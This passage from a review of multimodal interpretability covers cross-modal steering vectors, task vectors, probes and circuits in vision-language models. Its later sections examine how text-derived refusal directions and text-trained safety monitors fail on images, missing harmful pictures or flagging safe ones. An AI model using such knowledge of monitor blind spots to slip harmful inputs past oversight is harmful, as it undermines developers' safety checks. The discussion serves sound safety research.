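The paper's simplest experiment used a plain yellow-orange image and PaliGemma2-10B. It took a feature for "red" from a dictionary trained on the text-only model and added the feature's direction to the visual tokens at layer 20. As the strength rose, the model's preferred colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange, which peaked at a strength of 50, and then to red above 75. If the vector simply made the model say "red", there would be no obvious reason for "orange" to become more likely first.

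The main experiments used broader concepts, such as spatial relationships and counting. Gan and colleagues collected sentences containing words that express the concept, then subtracted the average activation of the other words from the average activation of the concept words, a method they call *mean shift*. For spatial relationships, this gives a direction for spatial words in general and doesn't separate "left" from "right". They also made vectors from dictionary features and from probes, but mean shift usually worked best.

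They tested the vectors on CV-Bench, a set of questions about pictures. They chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions and measured accuracy on 150 others. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write 30 prompts meant to improve the model's reasoning and kept the one that worked best on those 500 to 600 questions. The table gives the results for spatial questions, with changes in percentage points.

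| Model | Accuracy without steering | Vector added to text tokens | Added to visual tokens | Added to both | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 | −2.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 | +2.0 |

Steering clearly beats prompting here, but most of the benefit comes from steering text tokens. The visual-token column is the real test of transfer, and its three results are a gain of four correct answers out of 150, a loss of one, and a gain of five. For counting, no vector improved accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

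Gan and colleagues then tried the same layers and strengths on five other datasets. Mean shift improved accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for prompting. CLEVR, which tests counting, raised this average the most. Idefics3 improved from 59.8% to 94.0% on it, and without CLEVR the average gain is about 4.6 points.

Steering may not have improved Idefics3's recognition of the objects. Without steering, the model did worse on CLEVR than on the harder Super-CLEVR, where it scored 66.5%, so something other than vision may have limited its score. The vector might have changed how the model handled counting questions. The vectors also weren't very specific, since one for attributes improved answers about spatial relationships. These results show that text directions remain useful after a language model is trained on images. The colour experiment is better evidence that such a direction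 can change what a visual token represents.

### Picture vectors that change what a model writes

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used vectors computed from images to steer text. They computed the average difference between 100 pictures with a concept and 100 matching pictures without it, then added this vector while the model wrote. They tested six VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters and recorded how often the text expressed the concept. At the best layer, the average success rate was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice.

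But the vectors come from the last token of the input, not from the visual tokens. By then, attention has moved information out of the visual tokens, and the model is about to generate text. The vector for happiness could therefore represent something like "about to write 'happy'", much like the "say smile" feature that Tarng and colleagues found in Claude.

In the Gemma 3 models, vectors for abstract concepts worked best near the last layers, as would be expected if they prepare the model to produce a particular word. Emotion vectors worked best in the middle layers, which is harder to explain this way. A vector taken from the visual tokens themselves would be a cleaner test of this explanation.

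### Steering both ways in unified models

Zeng and colleagues ran that test in three unified models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Each model predicts text and image tokens one at a time with the same weights, so a researcher can find a vector in either modality and use it to steer either kind of output. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder that, like CLIP's, is aligned with language. Emu3.5 and Liquid use image tokens trained to reconstruct pixels, so transfer in those models is less likely to come from the encoder.

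The eight concepts were emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth (far or near), left-right position and colour (blue or red). For the image pairs, the researchers generated 100 pictures per concept and had an image-editing model change each one in both directions, for example by making the same person look sad and then happy. They averaged the activations over all visual tokens in a picture. For a sentence, they used only the activation at the last token, which was always the word for the property, such as "happy".

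To test text, they asked the model to describe a day in the city and include a given subject, which left plenty of room for a mood or a colour to appear. They steered every token the model generated and, for text, also the words in the prompt that named the subject. They did this in four neighbouring layers at a time (eight in Emu3.5), a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network.

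### The recovery measure

A steering vector derived from text could visibly change images and still be much less effective than one derived from images. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared each transferred vector with the *native* vector, which is derived from the same modality as the output.

Gemini 3.7 Flash compared a steered and an unsteered output, presented in random order, and judged which showed more of, say, happiness. In randomly chosen comparisons it judged sadness instead, so a vector couldn't score well just by making the output look strange. A correct answer counted as 1, and a wrong answer or a tie as 0. The average over 20 prompts is the *concept rate* at one steering strength. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the rates at all strengths as a number between 0 and 1.

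*Cross-modal recovery* is the transferred vector's AUC divided by the native vector's:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{img}} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text}\to\text{image})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image}\to\text{image})}, \qquad \mathrm{Rec}_{\text{txt}} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image}\to\text{text})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text}\to\text{text})}$$

The first modality in each pair is the vector's source, and the second is the output. A recovery of 1 means the transferred vector steers as well as the native one, and 0 means it has no effect.

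To check the judge, three people reviewed each of 320 other pairs of outputs. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the reviewers' majority verdict was 0.62. This agreement is good enough to distinguish a recovery of 0.9 from one of 0.3, but small differences between concepts don't mean much, especially with only 20 prompts per strength.

Recovery also doesn't compare vectors at equal strength. The researchers gave each setting its own range of strengths, which ended just past the point where the output broke down. When steering images, this range was 1.5 times as wide for text vectors as for native ones in UniAR, and about three times as wide in the other two models. A text vector can therefore have a recovery of 1 and still need much more strength than a native vector to achieve the same effect.

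### Which concepts transfer

In UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images and 74% on text. The table gives the recovery for each concept, and its last column gives the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors.

| Concept | Into images, all models and layers | Into text, all models and layers | Into images, UniAR middle layers | Into text, UniAR middle layers | Cosine, UniAR middle layers |
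|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Left-right position | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | Native vector too weak | −0.02 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
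| Mean | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.74 | |

The averages of 84% and 74% cover different sets of concepts. The image average includes left-right position, where transfer failed, but the text average excludes it because even the native vector barely worked. Without left-right position, the average recovery on images would be 95%, so transfer into images was easier than the two averages suggest.

On average, emotion transferred equally well in both directions, but its recovery on text ranged from 0.48 in Liquid's early layers to 1.59 in Emu3.5's late layers. Size transferred well in only one direction, with a recovery of 1.12 on images but only 0.32 on text.

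A text vector can have a recovery above 1, and so control images better than a vector made from images, without being especially good. Recovery also rises when the native image vector is weak. In the middle layers, native image vectors had an AUC of 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. A text vector with an AUC of 0.50 would steer equally well in UniAR and Emu3.5, but its recovery would be 0.60 in UniAR and 1.14 in Emu3.5. Zeng and colleagues think that weak native vectors explain most of the recoveries above 1 in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

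This affects the result for size. In UniAR, where native image vectors are strong, recovery for size on images was only 0.61 to 0.81, depending on the layers. Zeng and colleagues also used a second measure for images, which doesn't involve the judge and compares each output with reference images edited in both directions. By that measure, the text vector for size didn't shift UniAR's images at all. The vectors for most other concepts did, but in Emu3.5 and Liquid the changes were only a few points. The second measure therefore supports transfer into images much more strongly in UniAR than in the other two models.

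The near-zero results for left-right position are also less conclusive than they look. The researchers calculated recovery only where the native vector had an AUC of at least 0.2. For left-right position, only two of the nine combinations of model and layers met this threshold in each direction of transfer. In most cases, no vector could steer the models to the left or right, so the results can't show whether text and images share a direction for left-right position.

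### Parallel directions in separate regions

A happy-sad vector from text might point the same way as one from images for either of two reasons. Happy pictures could lie near happy sentences, and sad pictures near sad ones. Or pictures and sentences could occupy separate regions, with the direction from sad to happy being similar in both.

The evidence from UniAR supports separate regions. In the middle layers, the average happy picture is 53 times farther from the average happy sentence than from the average sad picture. Yet the two happy-sad vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.47, while random directions would typically be within 0.03 of zero. An example with three numbers per vector reproduces both figures:

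| Input | Happiness in both modalities | Happiness in text only | Modality offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy picture | 17 | 0 | −450 |
| Sad picture | 0 | 0 | −450 |
| Happy sentence | 8 | 15 | 450 |
| Sad sentence | 0 | 0 | 450 |

The happy picture is 17 units from the sad picture and about 900 from the happy sentence, a ratio of 53. Going from sad to happy changes a picture by (17, 0, 0) and a sentence by (8, 15, 0). The offset has dropped out, and the cosine similarity is

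$$\frac{17\times 8}{17\times 17} = \frac{8}{17} \approx 0.47$$

Adding the text vector to the sad picture gives (8, 15, −450). This point is still in the region for pictures, and it is about halfway to the happy picture along the first number. The change in the second number may do nothing to a picture or may have a side effect. Moving the full 17 units along the first number would take about twice as much of the text vector, which would explain why text vectors need larger strengths on images.

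The ratio is as high as 53 partly because the researchers made the pairs with an editing model that changed only the person's expression. Averaging over the whole picture dilutes that change, so happy and sad pictures are bound to be close. For the other concepts in UniAR, the ratio ranged from 7 to 40. Even at a ratio of 7, pictures with opposite properties are much closer to each other than to sentences with the same property.

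If vectors transfer because their directions are parallel, concepts with a higher cosine between their text and image vectors should transfer better. They do, but the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between cosine and average recovery across the three models, seven concepts and three layer ranges. For transfer into images, the correlation was 0.76 in UniAR but slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Native vectors are weak in those two models, which makes the recovery figures less reliable and may hide a relationship.

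Some steering vectors transfer between text and images even though the text and image vectors are almost at right angles. In UniAR, the depth vectors have a cosine of 0.03 but a recovery of 0.85 on images and 0.96 on text. In Emu3.5, the cosines are close to zero for every concept except colour, yet text vectors in the middle layers have an average recovery of 1.23 on images.

The text vectors' larger strengths can't explain this. For emotion in Emu3.5's middle layers, the cosine between the text and native vectors is 0.09. At the maximum strength of 5, the text vector moves a visual token by $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$ along the native direction, whereas the native vector moves it by up to 1.5. The text vector must therefore affect the picture mostly through other directions. When a model generates a picture from a description, attention brings information from the words to the image tokens.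 Perhaps a text vector resembles that information, which a vector made by averaging over finished pictures would not capture. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

The depth and emotion vectors show that transfer doesn't require a common direction, at least as researchers measure one. The measurement is imperfect because the image vector is an average over a whole picture, while the text vector comes from a single word. Emu3.5's image vector for emotion was also fairly unstable when the researchers recomputed it from half of the pairs, which would lower its cosine similarity with the text vector.

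### Formality, French and low resolution

Some properties, such as being in French, seem to belong to only one modality. Zeng and colleagues made vectors for several such properties and added them to the other modality in UniAR. They judged the results by inspecting examples, so the evidence is more anecdotal than for the eight main concepts.

| Property | Source of the vector | Effect in the other modality |
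|---|---|---|
| Formal or colloquial language | Sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go" | Pictures show suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry, or warmer and more cluttered scenes |
| French or English | Translated sentences | Pictures show mansard roofs, ornate shopfronts and invented French-looking words, or vinyl siding and English slogans |
| Chinese or English | Translated sentences | Pictures mostly gain lettering |
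| High or low resolution | Pictures with and without pixelation | Text becomes shorter and vaguer towards low resolution |
| Sharpness or motion blur | Pictures with and without blur | Text becomes calmer, or mentions speed and movement |
| Camera above or below | Edited pictures | Text hardly changes |

The resolution vector has the best control experiment. In one example, steering in the low-resolution direction shortened an answer from 65 words to 36, and the model wrote about a blurry view and not being sure what it was doing. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words, so steering alone doesn't shorten the text this much.

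The vectors evidently represent something broader than the difference between the paired inputs, since none of the formality sentences mentioned clothes. The model may have learned a general idea of formality, or it may have learned that formal writing tends to accompany pictures of people in suits. The training data could also have paired blurry pictures with short, uncertain captions. Associations like these could produce a common direction without an abstract concept such as formality. Scenes explicitly set in East Asia stayed East Asian at every strength of the French vector, so that vector mainly influences what the prompt leaves open.

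The camera vector clearly changed the viewpoint in pictures but had almost no effect on free text. When the model had to complete "The shot was taken from", the vector raised the probability of "below" from 3.7% to 12.8%. But "below" never became the most likely word, so a test based only on the model's output words would have found no transfer.

### The asymmetry in BAGEL

Wang and Li (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about transfer into text in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*. Zeng and colleagues report that Wang and Li's text vectors transferred well to image generation, but their image vectors had little effect on text. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, a unified model that generates images by diffusion.

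Zeng and colleagues also found transfer into text harder, with an average recovery of 0.68, compared with 1.04 for images. The two studies therefore disagree mostly about how large the asymmetry is. Their designs differ in several ways that could matter:

- BAGEL has separate weights for writing text and generating images, and different training objectives for the two. UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid use the same weights and the same objective for both.
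- Wang and Li made their image vectors from minimal pairs of text inputs, whereas Zeng and colleagues used pairs of pictures.
- Wang and Li measured the effect on text with closed questions, where a vector has to change the chosen answer to count. In free text, a steered mood or colour can show up anywhere.

BAGEL's architecture probably contributes to the limited transfer into text. Kang et al. (2026) trained unified models on one task and tested whether the same ability improved on another. It improved consistently in models with fully shared layers and a single visual encoder, but hardly at all in more loosely connected designs. BAGEL's architecture can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wang and Li also found limited transfer into text in autoregressive models, which generate images token by token.

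*Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for training, though with more uncertainty. Researchers taught a unified model 56 new concepts, either through understanding pictures or through generating them. Training on understanding gave the model about 54% of the generation ability that direct training could give, and training on generation gave it about 36% of the understanding ability, but the confidence intervals overlap. After learning concepts only by generating them, the model matched pictures with names in a four-way test about 60% of the time, up from 25%. Without the list of names, it produced the right one no more often than before. Transfer appeared only in the closed test here, so closed questions don't always make transfer into text look weaker.

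Zeng and colleagues tried BAGEL early in their project, but diffusion made the experiments much more complicated, and they doubted that the model was unified enough for their question. Repeating their tests on BAGEL, with vectors from real picture pairs and free text as the output, would help separate the effects of BAGEL's architecture from those of Wang and Li's method.

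## Probes and task representations carried between text and images

A steering vector carries a property such as happiness from one modality to the other. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task, such as naming a country's capital, can also be carried over to a picture after a VLM has worked it out from written examples.

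### Task vectors

If a prompt lists five pairs such as "Greece: Athens" and then a new country, a language model will usually answer with that country's capital, even though the prompt never states the rule. Earlier research on text-only models found that the activation at one position, the colon before the next answer, can summarise the task. This activation is called the *task vector*.

Luo and colleagues ran a VLM on text examples $p_{\text{txt}}$ and saved the output $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ at the last colon. They then gave the model a picture $x_{\text{img}}$, say of a flag, followed by a colon and no examples. At the same layer, they replaced the colon's activation with the saved one and let the model continue:

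$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = f(p_{\text{txt}}), \qquad y = f_{\text{patch}}(x_{\text{img}} \mid \mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

The six tasks were to name a country's capital or currency from its flag, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and the colour or flavour of a fruit or vegetable. An answer counted as correct only if its first token matched the label. Of the three models, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 are adapter-based, and Mantis-Fuyu is an early-fusion model. The table gives average accuracy on pictures.

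| How the model receives the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Text examples as a task vector | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image examples in the prompt | Not tested | 18% | 43% |
| Image examples as a task vector | Not tested | 20% | 31% |

Text examples in the prompt hardly improved on the 14% that a model would score by always giving the most common answer among the examples. The models often described the picture or repeated the input instead of doing the task. The same examples worked much better when given as a single vector.

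The text vector's advantage over image examples does not hold across all tasks. In Idefics2, its higher average comes almost entirely from the task on words for young animals, where it scored 62% and image examples in the prompt scored 12%. On the other five tasks, the text vector averaged 48% and image examples 49%. In LLaVA, the text vector did no better on young animals and flavours than always giving the most common answer.

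Text examples in the prompt sometimes work. On three tasks made from ordinary questions about photographs, where the text examples were detailed descriptions, Idefics2 scored 63% with the examples in the prompt and 69% with the vector.

Task vectors from the original language models also work in VLMs, so the VLMs still use a form of the task representation learned from text alone. Luo and colleagues took vectors from Vicuna and Mistral, the text-only models underlying LLaVA and Idefics2, and patched them into the VLMs. Accuracy was 37% in LLaVA and 52% in Idefics2, slightly higher than with the VLMs' own text vectors. For the same examples, the cosine similarity between the VLM's vectors and its base model's was 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors.

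### What the task vector shares

The vector specifies what to do with the flag but not which country the flag belongs to. The model still has to recognise the flag from the visual tokens, which the patch doesn't change. It could do this with features that words never activate, convert the result into something like the country's name, and then apply a rule learned from text. Successful patching therefore doesn't require the flag and the country's name to share a representation in the layers that recognise the flag.

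In a middle layer of Idefics2, task vectors from text and images clustered by task, while the embeddings of the example words and pictures clustered by modality. With the logit lens, the top word decoded from the activation at the colon was "headquarters" for the capitals task in both modalities. This happened in the task phase, which ran from roughly halfway through the layers to the last tenth, where the answer appeared.

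Each picture in the image examples comes with a written answer, so a model can infer the capitals task from "Athens", "Rome" and "Paris" without using the flags. The similarity between text and image task vectors may therefore come partly from the answers. Giving the model the answers with blank pictures would show how much they contribute, but Luo and colleagues report no such control.

Luo and colleagues tested every combination of text and image examples and queries. In Idefics2, vectors from text examples scored 65% on text queries and 51% on image queries, while vectors from image examples scored 42% and 31%. They suggest that image examples give noisier vectors because the model has to recognise each picture before it can work out the task.

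### Training a probe on text and testing it on pictures

A probe can test more directly whether a word and a picture have something in common. A linear probe computes a score and compares it with a threshold $t$:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}, \qquad \text{answer "yes" if } \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} > t$$

Researchers learn $\mathbf{w}$ and $t$ from text activations, then apply both unchanged to image activations. They also need a probe trained on images for comparison, because the text-trained probe may score poorly when the model has failed to recognise the picture. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), for example, text-only probes favoured the intended answer on 92–96% of examples, compared with 69–91% for image-only probes. A text-trained probe that scored 75% on such pictures might have lost very little accuracy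 in the transfer.

A probe can also fail just because the modality gap has shifted its threshold. In the toy model with a two-number residual stream, the second number is 5 for every text token. A probe trained on text can put some weight on this number without making errors, because the threshold can offset the constant amount it adds. For example, the probe's weights could be (1, 0.2) and its threshold 1.5.

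| Input | Vector | Score | Answer | Score after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bridge" | (1, 5) | 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Another word | (0, 5) | 1 | No | −0.5 |
| A patch of the bridge | (1, −5) | 0 | No | 0.5 |
| Another patch | (0, −5) | −1 | No | −0.5 |

The probe classifies all the text correctly, but it answers "no" to every patch. If half the patches show the bridge, its accuracy on them is 50%, the same as guessing. The probe's direction is still right for images, because the patch of the bridge scores exactly 1 higher than the other patch, as with the words. Subtracting each modality's average vector (*centring*) and moving the threshold to 0 makes every answer correct.

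Researchers can detect this without centring by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and here it is 1 for both words and patches. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses AUROC to test whether truth probes transfer between text tasks. A search found no study that trains a truth probe on text and tests it on pictures, though one may exist.

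Another confound is where the activations come from. A text probe often uses the last token, where attention has gathered information from the whole sentence, while an image vector is often an average over hundreds of visual tokens. Even within text, the position can change what a probe measures. *HARC* (2026) extracts a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at a later token. So researchers should use the same position in both modalities, or at least check that the text probe still works on text after averaging.

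The label a probe predicts may also be readable from the prompt. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes on an object's visual tokens to predict whether a question placed before the picture referred to that object. Accuracy started near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance in every layer under three control prompts that didn't state the goal, so the label had reached the visual tokens from the text.

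Safety probes are especially prone to responding to the prompt's wording rather than the picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the same unsafe picture with openly harmful or innocuous wording, and the two versions separate clearly along a refusal direction. A fair test therefore uses the same neutral prompt with every picture. The safe and unsafe pictures should also match in brightness, style and any writing they contain. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) notes that researchers commonly report a safety probe's accuracy without ruling out such low-level cues.

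A standard control for memorisation is to train the probe on shuffled labels and check that it does badly, as in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025). Successful transfer to another modality is also some evidence against memorisation, because a probe that had memorised particular sentences would not work on photographs.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for horizontal position that was only 60% accurate on vertical position, yet amplifying the probe's direction corrected a third of the model's errors about vertical position. Conversely, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work in which directions found by probes had no effect on the output.

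### Emotion in stories and faces

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, compared directions for six emotions in three VLMs of about 8 billion parameters. For each emotion, they averaged activations over stories or pictures and subtracted the average of all six emotions, which removes any constant offset between the modalities. They also removed directions that varied among neutral inputs. They still pooled the two modalities differently, averaging text activations from the 50th token onward and image activations over all visual tokens.

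The text and image directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. To test whether the six emotions were nevertheless arranged the same way in both, the researchers fitted a rotation from text to images on five emotions and applied it to the sixth. For one collection of real faces and two of synthetic pictures, the cosine similarity for the sixth emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, higher than with shuffled pairings in all 27 comparisons. For RAF-DB, another collection of real faces, it was 0.08 to 0.21, and higher than with shuffled pairings in only four of nine comparisons.

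The image directions from RAF-DB placed disgust closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, than those from the other collections did. A poor result on one set of photographs may therefore be due more to the photographs and their labels than to the modality.

Adding the text directions to the visual tokens of faces shifted the model's judgment towards the chosen emotion about as much as adding image directions did. A probe using the unrotated text direction could still do badly on faces, because most of the image direction does not lie along it.

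### Refusal directions from text

A *refusal direction* is usually the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests it refuses and on harmless ones it answers. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed it from text and applied it to safe and unsafe pictures that five VLMs were asked to caption. All the activations come from the last input token, so the position is the same for text and images.

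Their method reads the direction before it steers. With $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ as the average activation for randomly coloured pictures, it changes the activation only if

$$(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}} > 0$$

In that case it adds a step along $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. The step's length is the distance to the nearer of the text averages for refused and accepted requests, so even a picture barely above zero can get a large step. So the direction works much like a probe with its threshold at 0. Without centring, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is zero.

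Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate for safe pictures, then for unsafe ones. The last column is for SASA, a classifier that other researchers trained on multimodal data.

| Model | No intervention | Text direction, not centred | Text direction, centred | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% | 71.1% / 90.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% | 15.2% / 64.2% |
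| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% | 4.9% / 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% | 2.5% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% | 13.7% / 65.1% |

The displaced threshold occurs in Molmo2. Without centring, the model refused almost every picture, safe or not. Subtracting the average for coloured pictures with no recognisable content separated most of the unsafe pictures from the safe ones, and eight coloured pictures worked nearly as well as 128. In the two Qwen models, though, the uncentred direction already separated the pictures well, and centring slightly narrowed the gap between refusal rates for unsafe and safe pictures.

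SASA is the closest comparison here to a probe trained on images. The centred text direction separated safe from unsafe pictures more widely than SASA did in four of the five models. But SASA was trained on data from elsewhere, and it replaces the answer instead of steering the model, so its results don't show the best result possible on these pictures. Using the text direction also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark, from 35.6% to 24.5%.

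Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, studied three models that accept images and sound. They measured how far each input had moved from its text equivalent (its *drift*) and how well a direction derived from text separated the harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. The larger the drift, the more the two groups overlapped. Centring can't reduce this overlap, because subtracting one vector from every activation shifts both groups by the same amount.

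When Guo and colleagues subtracted the drift in earlier layers, however, the groups separated better in later layers and fewer attacks succeeded. The drift vector was at right angles to the refusal direction, so subtracting it didn't simply add refusal. Subtracting too much of it damaged the models' general abilities.

### Monitors built from text alone

There is little evidence that a safety monitor trained on text would work on images, though it would be convenient because developers have far more labelled text about harmful requests than labelled pictures. These safety studies mostly measure whether a model refuses after an intervention, not how accurately a fixed text-trained probe classifies pictures. They do show that such a monitor could miss harmful images or flag harmless ones.

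In D'Incà and colleagues' experiments, safe pictures lay on the refusal side, so an uncentred monitor would raise false alarms. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in four VLMs, two of them versions of LLaVA. Most unsafe requests that included a picture fell on the non-refusal side of a boundary derived from text, so a monitor using it would miss them. Pushing activations across the boundary still affected behaviour, making the models refuse even harmless requests. The two studies differ in their models, prompts and pictures, and a developer with only text data couldn't tell which error to expect.

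Refusal may also be the wrong thing to monitor. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) shows that text-only models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, and that steering with them can have opposite effects. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten VLMs refused fewer than 26% of harmful pictures paired with a harmless question. A monitor that uses a refusal direction could miss such inputs even if the model had recognised the harm.

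A useful test would be to train probes for harmfulness and for refusal on text, fix their thresholds, and run them on safe and unsafe pictures with the same neutral prompt. It would compare their missed cases and false alarms, before and after centring, with those of a probe trained on pictures.

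## Separate circuits and knowledge that does not carry over

Probes and steering vectors test directions in a model's activations, but they don't identify the attention heads and neurons that use those directions. To find out whether a model uses the same heads and neurons for text and images, researchers look for the circuit that performs a task in each modality and compare the two.

### How researchers find and compare circuits

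In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in three VLMs. Each component in their circuits is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. They paired each prompt $p$, whose answer is $r$, with a similar prompt $p'$, whose answer is $r'$. For counting, $p$ might list three bananas and $p'$ two.

*Patching* a component means running the model on $p$ but giving that component the activation it has on $p'$. The effect is the change in the *logit difference* (LD), which is the model's score for $r$ minus its score for $r'$. A large change means the component carries information the answer depends on.

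A separate run for every component would take too long, so the researchers use *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects together from derivatives, much like the attribution scores for neurons in GPT-J:

$$E(u) = \left|\big(a_u(p')-a_u(p)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\right)_{i}\right|$$

Here $a_u(p)$ is the activation of component $u$ on prompt $p$. If patching would raise an activation from 2 to 5 and the average derivative is −0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The derivative can vary a lot between the two prompts, so the researchers average it over $k=5$ steps, each using a different mixture of the two prompts' input embeddings.

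The highest-scoring components form the circuit. To check that they are enough, the researchers leave the circuit alone, patch everything else, and calculate the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

where $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}$ is the logit difference after patching every component. If the full model has a logit difference of 6, the fully patched one −4 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that exceeded 80%. On average, this took 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens to process.

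Two circuits can overlap by accident. Random sets containing 7% and 15% of the components would have an IoU of about 0.05. The researchers therefore rescale the overlap so that chance is 0 and identical circuits score 1:

$$\mathrm{NIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

Rescaling would turn an IoU of 0.15 into about 0.11. The rescaled score can't reach 1 if the circuits differ in size. If the image circuit had 15% of the components and contained the whole text circuit, which had 7%, the IoU would be 7/15 and the rescaled score only 0.44. Nikankin and colleagues report sizes only for whole circuits, so it's unclear how much differences in size lower their scores at particular positions.

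### The same task in words and in pictures

The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. All three have an adapter, but Gemma's language model also learned from pictures during its original training. Each of the five tasks has a text version and an image version:

| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of objects |
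| Arithmetic | A typed calculation | The calculation written on a white background |
| Spatial ordering | A description of four coloured objects in a row | A rendered scene with four objects |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph |
| Sentiment | A short description of a scene | A generated picture of one |

The models usually did better with text. Qwen2-VL, for instance, solved 99% of the typed calculations but 68% of those shown as pictures. Pixtral, however, did better with pictures on counting and spatial ordering.

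The researchers divided each prompt into the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the query (such as "How many bananas are there?") and the last position, where the model produces its answer. A word in a list has no single matching patch in a picture, so at the data positions they compared heads and neurons ignoring position.

They also swapped parts of the text and image circuits. For example, they replaced the text circuit's query components with the image circuit's and measured the resulting circuit's faithfulness on text prompts. They did the reverse for images and averaged the two scores. The swap changes only which components are left unpatched and moves no activations between modalities.

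| Position | Overlap above chance | Effect of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% on average | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% on average | Little loss |

The text and image circuits consist mostly of different components, but outside the data positions either set can perform the task. Redundancy would explain this. Suppose ten heads carry the word "bananas" from the query to the last position, and any three of them are enough. Small differences in attribution scores could put three heads in the text circuit and three others in the image circuit. The circuits would then share none of these heads, even though all six would carry the word in both modalities.

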